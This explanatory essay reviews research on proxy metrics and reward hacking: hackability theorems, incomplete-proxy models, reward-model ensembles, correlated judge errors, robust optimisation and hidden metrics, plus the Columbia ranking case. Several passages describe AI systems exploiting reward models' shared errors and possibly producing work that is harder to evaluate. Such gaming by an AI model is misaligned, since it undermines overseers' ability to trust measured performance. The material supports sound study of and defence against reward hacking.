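A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

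One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| Value to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable |

In the first row, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two clean. Adding the bedroom to the reward removes every such conflict, even though the reward still omits the kitchen. So an extra metric can sometimes make an incomplete proxy safe. In the last row, the reward covers every room but has the wrong weights. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom together than for cleaning the kitchen, although the owner values a clean kitchen more.

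These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the second proxy becomes hackable too. A 50% chance of cleaning the attic scores higher on that proxy than cleaning the kitchen for certain, but is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their result applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and covers all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for any smaller set that contains an open region, which roughly means a policy together with every slight adjustment to its probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies that are close to the best and the set of all policies that nearly always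 take the same action in a given state.

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't rate them all equally. But this result doesn't give designers a way to find such a proxy.

The example feed shows the difference between the two results. Before the quiz arrives, S ranks the outrage clip A, the friend's update B and the explainer C in the same order as their true value V, so a platform that shows only one of these items can't lower V by raising S. But if it shows C three-quarters of the time and A otherwise, S averages 7.5 and V averages 6.5. Switching from B, which scores 7 on both, to this mixture raises S and lowers V.

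The same theorem applies to a composite as to any other proxy, so even slightly wrong weights will usually make it hackable. But the theorem doesn't measure the damage. The mixture leaves the user only half a point worse off, and a platform that fully maximised S would show C, the best item. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that preventing hacking in practice means limiting the available policies or the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

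### What a strong optimiser does to an omitted quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. The main result rests on these assumptions:

- People always prefer more of every attribute, and the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes.
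- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The optimiser pushes the proxy to its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible to achieve or worse than any level of utility chosen in advance.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, people's true utility eventually falls to or below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The lower the level, the further the omitted attribute may have to be able to fall. The fourth assumption is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxies would not guarantee this drop in utility.

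Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each start at 1 and the other two each start at 7 (these values are invented), so true utility is 16. The designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as their proxy.

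As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, total utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. An optimiser too weak to raise the proxy above 10 would have stopped at that maximum of total utility. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models.

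Strongly optimising a proxy can cause a large loss even when the proxy's error is small. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can reach a highly rewarded goal through an intermediate stage, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate stage, where it gives a reward one-twentieth as large as the goal's. The system maximises its average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate stage and never reaching the goal.

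That example is deliberately extreme. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 experimental study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The sceptic's third claim therefore describes a serious risk rather than a certainty, and becomes more plausible as the optimiser searches more widely.

### Why the loss can still shrink

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can also test the sceptic's conclusion. The table shows the final true utility when the proxy is the sum of one, two, three or all four attributes. The first column of results uses their limit on the squares. The second uses an invented limit that meets all the conditions of their theorem: the sum of e raised to the power of each attribute can't exceed 4, and no attribute can fall below −10.

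| Attributes in the proxy | Utility with the limit on squares | Utility with the exponential limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −28.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −18.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −9.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |

Each attribute added to the proxy reduces the loss in both columns. If attributes in the second column could fall to −100, a proxy with three of them would end at about −99, so optimizing a proxy that measures most of the goal can still end in disaster. A proxy with only one would end at about −299. Incomplete proxies can therefore differ greatly in how much loss they cause, even if a theorem shows that none of them is safe.

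The sceptic's argument shows that some harmful option may still get a high score, but not that the loss will be as large as before. The table overstates the benefit of added metrics, because it assumes that each one measures its attribute perfectly and has the right weight. When an added metric is badly measured, the outcome depends on where the optimiser puts its effort, and the brevity rewards in the language-model experiments show that such a metric can make things worse.

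Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to optimise an incomplete proxy without causing harm. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, any rise in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommender example, a little more of the shared resource initially adds seven times as much utility through revenue as through well-being, so the proxy should include revenue. When all four attributes reach 5, that ratio is 1 and the optimiser should stop.

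Regular revision guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. If the optimiser might waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to turn it off immediately. People also need to know how much the omitted attributes matter at each stage. That could be hard for a platform that left out well-being because it couldn't measure it.

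### The practical case for several metrics

Thomas and Uminsky disagree with the sceptic, and recommend a varied set of metrics partly because it reduces gaming. They also advise against combining the metrics into a single score. To judge how well a technology company treats under-represented groups, for example, they would look at promotion, retention and ownership as well as hiring, and listen to people who work there.

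In a 2009 article, Andrew Likierman argues that gaming several metrics at once is much harder than gaming one. His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity, mentoring and service to clients. A lawyer can no longer earn the largest bonus just by recording more hours. But a bonus is a single amount of money, so the firm still has to combine the seven criteria. The example also includes no measurement of whether gaming fell.

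Thomas and Uminsky's other recommendations, to use qualitative accounts and involve the people affected, answer the sceptic better because they bring in information that the score doesn't contain. In England's emergency departments, a patient survey helped because patients had no target to meet. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of those surveyed said they had been.

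### Columbia University and the U.S. News ranking

The U.S. News ranking of American universities is a difficult case for the idea that using many indicators prevents gaming. In 2022, a survey of senior staff at other institutions made up 20% of each university's score, and the other 80% came from numerical data the university had collected. Columbia University had risen from 18th in 1988 to second, tied with Harvard and MIT.

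Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked its figures against other records. In February 2022, Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, reported these discrepancies, all of them in the university's favour:

| Indicator | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | part of 8% for class size | 82.5% | about 62.7–66.9% |
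| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most about 96% |
| Faculty who work full time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8–11 |

For class sizes, Thaddeus compiled enrolments from Columbia's public online directory. He couldn't tell which graduate-level classes had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the share twice, once with all of those classes and once with none. For full-time faculty, he used numbers that Columbia had filed with the federal government. Columbia had reported 1,662 part-time faculty outside medicine to the government, but only 173 to U.S. News.

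Some of the disputes were about definitions. Thaddeus objected that Columbia's spending on instruction included much of the cost of patient care at its medical centre. According to Poets&Quants (2022), Columbia replied that the doctors who provide this care may be training students at the same time.

U.S. News said it asked Columbia in March to substantiate its data, according to Bwog, a Columbia news site. On 30 June, Boyce (2022) announced in *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* that Columbia would submit no data that year while it reviewed its figures. In September the university conceded two of Thaddeus's points. Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* attributes the errors in class size and faculty degrees to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". Erudera's *Columbia University Admits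 Giving Incorrect Data to U.S. News Rankings* puts the corrected share of faculty with the highest degree in their field at 95.3%.

Columbia fell to 18th in the new ranking, as BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* reports. The size of the drop doesn't show how much the errors had raised its earlier rank, because the university had submitted no new data. The public record also doesn't establish that anyone deliberately falsified the figures. Even so, the case shows a weakness in Likierman's argument. Several metrics are harder to game when each takes separate effort, but a university that supplies most of its own data can raise several at once by changing how it counts.

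Another indicator from the same university would not have fixed this. The errors came to light because somebody compared the submissions with independent records. Columbia had made that harder by not publishing a Common Data Set, a standard form that shows how a university arrived at such figures. All the other Ivy League universities published one, and Columbia began to do so in September 2022.

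Even with better checking, some accurate numbers would mean little. The 66 members of Columbia's undergraduate faculty without the highest degree in their field included a Nobel laureate, so replacing them with people with doctorates could have raised the score and made the university worse. Thaddeus also says that Columbia's online engineering programme put its students into very small sections that existed mainly on paper, then reported those as its class sizes. The programme could have made its classes look as small as it liked without changing how it taught anyone.

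## When an added metric reduces the loss

Unlike Columbia's indicators, many metrics each take separate effort, and whoever is being judged has to decide how to divide it. Economists' models of this decision help show whether adding a metric reduces the loss when the composite is still incomplete, a question the sceptic's four-step argument leaves open.

### Dividing effort among tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer whose worker has several tasks, or one task with several aspects. They used the example of a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure.

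In the model, the worker divides effort among the tasks. The employer sees only noisy measurements of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measurement. The best rates maximise the two sides' joint gain:

benefit of the work − worker's cost of effort − ½ × worker's risk aversion × variance of pay

When setting a pay rate for each task, the employer has to allow for the worker choosing whatever effort leaves them best off. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should therefore be for every task that competes with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when some of the measurements are good.

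Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest redesigning the jobs. An employer can give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give another worker the rest. A school might have separate teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking, so that a bonus for test scores could not take time away from teaching higher-level thinking.

### An effort model for AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI systems. The output has several qualities, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The system has a limited budget of effort, such as computation, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The system behaves as if it gave each quality one of these weights:

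- measured: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true value to the designer, and r is its weight in the reward. A share λ of the system's motivation comes from the metrics, and the rest comes from the designer's aims, so far as the system has absorbed them.

Wang and Huang prove that if λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the evaluation leaves out at least one quality, the system never divides its effort in the best way, and the total value is lower than it could be. Unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they would under the best division. They therefore call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But their proof compares incomplete measurement with the ideal rather than two metrics with one, so it can't show that a further metric fails to help.

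A small example can. Suppose there are three qualities, the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the budget is 3. Half of the system's motivation comes from the metrics, and each metric has a reward weight of 1. The system then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights above:

| Qualities with value | Qualities measured | Effort on 1, 2 and 3 | Value | Best possible value |
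|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 2.89 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2.4, 0, 0.6 | 2.32 | 2.45 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.12 | 2.45 |

When all three qualities have value, the second metric cuts the loss by about a third, from 0.17 to 0.11, but quality 3 gets a third less effort than before. The loss has shrunk and shifted towards quality 3, so someone who checked only that quality would wrongly conclude that the new metric had made things worse overall.

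In the last two rows, quality 2 is worthless. Measuring it takes effort away from both qualities that matter and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.33. This case drops Wang and Huang's assumption that every quality has some value. The case is realistic because metrics often reward things that nobody wants for their own sake, as the reward for negative answers did in the mathematics experiments.

### How a metric for something valuable can add to the loss

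Even when the assumption holds, another metric can do harm if its reward weight is too high. In the first row of the table, adding a metric for quality 2 helps only if that metric's weight is below 1.6. With a weight of 4, the system spends 2.5 of its 3 units of effort on quality 2, and the value falls to 2.53.

The number of metrics already in use matters too. If the evaluation measures nothing, the system in this model divides its effort perfectly, because only the absorbed aims guide it and it always spends the whole budget. The first metric causes the loss. With thirty equally valuable qualities and the same settings otherwise, the loss changes like this:

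| Qualities measured, out of 30 | Loss, as a share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 0% |

Each added metric makes the outcome worse up to the tenth and better after that, even though every one measures something valuable without error. The turning point depends on λ, which sets how much of the system's motivation comes from the metrics. If 90% does, the turning point comes after about three metrics. If all of it does, every correctly weighted metric after the first improves the outcome.

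The case for adding metrics is therefore strongest for something like a ranking formula, whose output depends only on its terms. It is weaker for a conscientious teacher, or for a language model that already behaves well in ways nobody measures.

This pattern weakens one of Wang and Huang's claims. They argue that the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools an AI system can use, because designers also care about how the tools work together. If one pair of tools in five interacts, ten tools bring 19 qualities and twenty bring 58, so coverage falls from 53% to 34% even if a team doubles its checks from 10 to 20. Falling coverage is a plausible worry, but Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit also requires the loss to grow whenever coverage falls. Their main result doesn't establish this, and the thirty-quality example is a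 counterexample.

The paper also predicts that a measured quality gets too little effort when its reward weight is below its true value, but this does not always hold. If the reward weight in the first row of the earlier table drops to 0.9, quality 1 still gets 1.93 units of effort, nearly twice the ideal amount, because the other two qualities have no metric. The effort a quality gets depends on how strong the system's incentive to improve it is compared with its incentives to improve the others.

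The model leaves out two possible benefits of metrics. It assumes total effort is fixed, so a metric can't get anyone to work harder, which is often the reason for having one. It also treats qualities as separate, but in practice careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. A metric for accuracy would then improve coherence too, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links reduce the distortion. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that a sufficiently capable system would start producing work that is harder to evaluate, which could defeat attempts to improve the metrics.

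### Errors that metrics share

So far each metric has measured its own quality perfectly. A different reason for adding metrics is to get several imperfect measurements of the same quality and average them. Suppose each of k proxies has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance:

σ²(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

Averaging four proxies leaves 25% of the error variance of a single proxy if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it leaves 62.5%, and adding more proxies can't bring that below 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so four judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

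*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) calculates how correlated errors affect the accuracy of combined judges. Suppose each judge alone is right 84% of the time. Four judges with unrelated errors are right about 98% of the time when combined. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges are right about 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%.

Language models' errors can be very highly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because a user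 may not know in advance which model will be best.

Optimisation makes shared errors more harmful. Suppose best-of-n sampling chooses among K candidates by the judges' average score. If very large errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit excludes any error that is the same for every answer to a question, since it can't affect which one wins. With 100 candidates and an error variance of 1 for each judge, the limit is 3.0 for one judge, 1.5 for four judges with uncorrelated errors, and 2.4 for four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

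Searching through more candidates can cancel the benefit of adding judges. With the correlated judges, going from 100 candidates to about 1,600 brings the limit back to 3.0. If the judges' errors were unrelated, it would take 100 million candidates to do the same.

Checking how much the judges disagree reveals only the errors they don't share. If four judges all overrate confident answers by one point, their scores look exactly like those of four accurate judges whose confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these situations apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

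An outside measure has its own errors. If a team treats one stronger model as the truth, any random error in that model will look like an error that all the judges share. The researchers' remedy is to use two outside measures that are likely to go wrong in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate judge.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models that do the same job. Two research teams tested ensembles of reward models in 2023, using language models much smaller than today's.

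*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models instead of one. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order in which they saw the examples. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 25% of the examples, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

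They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the average;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the variance of the five scores.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by as much as 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimisation, but the researchers saw none with the other two methods.

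Under reinforcement learning, using the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. To eliminate it, Coste and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Taking the lowest reward failed in the mathematics experiments, where correctness and brevity were separate qualities. Here all five models estimate the same quality, so a low score from one is a reason to doubt the others' higher scores.

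Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in their later training on human preferences. In the other, the initial training also started from different random values. The second kind generalised better, and both did better than a single model. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the models in an ensemble shared some errors, and the language model learned to exploit them.

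The two results can be reconciled. Coste and colleagues measured success with the gold model, so any flaw it shared with the five proxies counted as good quality. Their experiment could show that an ensemble removes the errors its members don't share, but it would have missed some of the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Later work has tried to make ensembles more efficient and more varied. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers save computation by attaching several small scoring layers to one large shared model. Others train a separate set of small add-on parameters for each member, which reduced reward hacking more than separate scoring layers alone. A third approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one. More recent designs divide a reward model into specialised parts and send each answer to the most relevant parts.

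None of these designs guarantees that the members make different mistakes. Using judges from different companies does not guarantee this either, since Afrin and Shihab cite recent studies that found correlated failures across large families of models.

### Rare but very large errors

Two kinds of error with the same variance can differ greatly in how often they are extreme. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height.

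Suppose each of four reward models has a 1% chance of overrating an answer by ten points or more, and their errors are unrelated. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average of the four is at least ten points too high less than twice in a million answers. If the chance instead falls only with the square of the error, an error of forty points or more is one-sixteenth as likely as an error of ten or more. A single model then raises the average by at least ten points on its own about once in 400 answers. A system that draws thousands of answers will find some that are overrated this much.

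The lowest of the four scores is ten points too high only if all four models make a large error at once. That happens once in 100 million answers under either distribution. Taking the lowest score is therefore much safer than averaging when errors have heavy tails, as long as the models' errors are unrelated.

Heavy tails don't determine how bad the outcome will be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens to the goal as the proxy rises without limit. Earlier researchers had assumed that the proxy's error is unrelated to the goal, and found that heavier tails in the error made the outcome worse when the goal had a light tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error and the goal to be related.

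If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal still rises with the proxy as long as the goal varies more than the error, even if the error is related to the goal. The researchers call this case "benign", although the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the highest-scoring options.

They then construct a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Among options whose proxy score is above a high threshold m, the goal's average value is roughly proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where a higher b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter if b is 3, and to a sixteenth if b is 5. A lighter tail therefore gives a worse result in this example, which is the opposite of the earlier finding.

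This is a single constructed example, but the relation it assumes is natural when people game a metric. Someone with good work has less need to inflate its score, so the worst items may well have the largest errors, like the quiz in the four-item feed. A designer choosing a second metric should therefore check which items have the first metric's largest errors, as well as how large those errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies could be key to reducing the problem, but leave this for future work.

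### Training against the worst plausible goal

Ensembles guard against the errors of particular reward models. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) try to guard against every error of a certain size. They start from a *reference policy*, existing behaviour that people consider acceptable, and assume that the proxy has a known correlation with the true reward on this behaviour. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, and the method trains the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

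This sounds as though it would require an endless search for bad cases, but the worst case has an exact formula. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from the reference. If the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, the true reward improves by at least:

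rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

The formula multiplies the proxy's gain by r, then subtracts a penalty for any change in behaviour beyond what that gain required. Suppose P is 2 and D is 5. If r is 0.9, the true reward must improve by at least 1.36 standard deviations. If r is 0.4, the same policy could lower the true reward by 0.12 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and tomato watering, as well as language-model training. In the pandemic test, the proxy left out the political cost that the true reward included. The method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalises departures from a reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. The researchers tried an ensemble of reward models only in the language-model test, where it improved the true reward only slightly over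 the reference policy and did less well in the worst case.

The method's worst-case advantage over the ensemble is unsurprising, because only the method trains for the worst case. Its guarantee depends on r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. The researchers tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. If the set of possible goals is too broad, the system may become too cautious to be useful.

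One version of the method can help a designer decide what to measure next. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and acceleration, and identifies which weights would hurt the trained policy most. Those weights indicate where the proxy is most open to exploitation. This version lost much of its advantage when the researchers evaluated it on features not used in training, so it is a poor guide to qualities missing from the known features.

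### Metrics that stay hidden

All these methods assume that the optimiser knows the metrics, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends sometimes keeping them secret. He generally supports adding metrics. Judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic gives no weight to science or art, and even a crude measure of those subjects can help. But he warns that extra metrics help little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more subjects doesn't stop students from cheating on tests, and it takes more time away from lessons.

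A new limit can become a target. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, so some crews may be working longer than they did before anyone measured their hours.

He describes three ways of making metrics harder to game, each with its own costs:

- *Secret metrics*: people can't aim at a measure they don't know about. But they can often work it out from who gets rewarded, and managers may leak it.
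- *Metrics chosen afterwards*: an organisation announces that it will set some of the weights, or discard some of the measures, once the work is done. This discourages gaming, but it delays feedback and can look like favouritism.
- *Randomised metrics*: chance decides which measures count, or how much. Gaming any one of them pays less, but people may find the system unfair and lose motivation.

In the effort model, if all three qualities have value, the employer can measure just one, chosen at random after the work is finished. Each quality has the same chance of being measured, so a worker who responds to the average reward divides effort equally and produces the full value of 3. Announcing two metrics in advance produced only 2.89. One measurement therefore creates the same incentives as measuring all three, but only if the employer can measure whichever quality is chosen.

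Choosing the metric at random is less effective against a training algorithm, because over thousands of steps a reward drawn at random each time averages out to a weighted sum, which the algorithm can exploit like any other. To keep a metric hidden from the algorithm, a laboratory has to leave it out of training and use it only to check the result.

Even when a metric is hidden, each use reveals some information about it. Suppose a team trains twenty equally good versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the hidden metric. If the errors in those scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, even though no version was trained on the metric. If the team then builds the next twenty versions from the winner, it is slowly optimising the metric it meant to keep separate. Manheim advises using a secret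 metric once and then replacing it, as schools do when they write a new exam each year. Students who know what kinds of question to expect still have an advantage, though.
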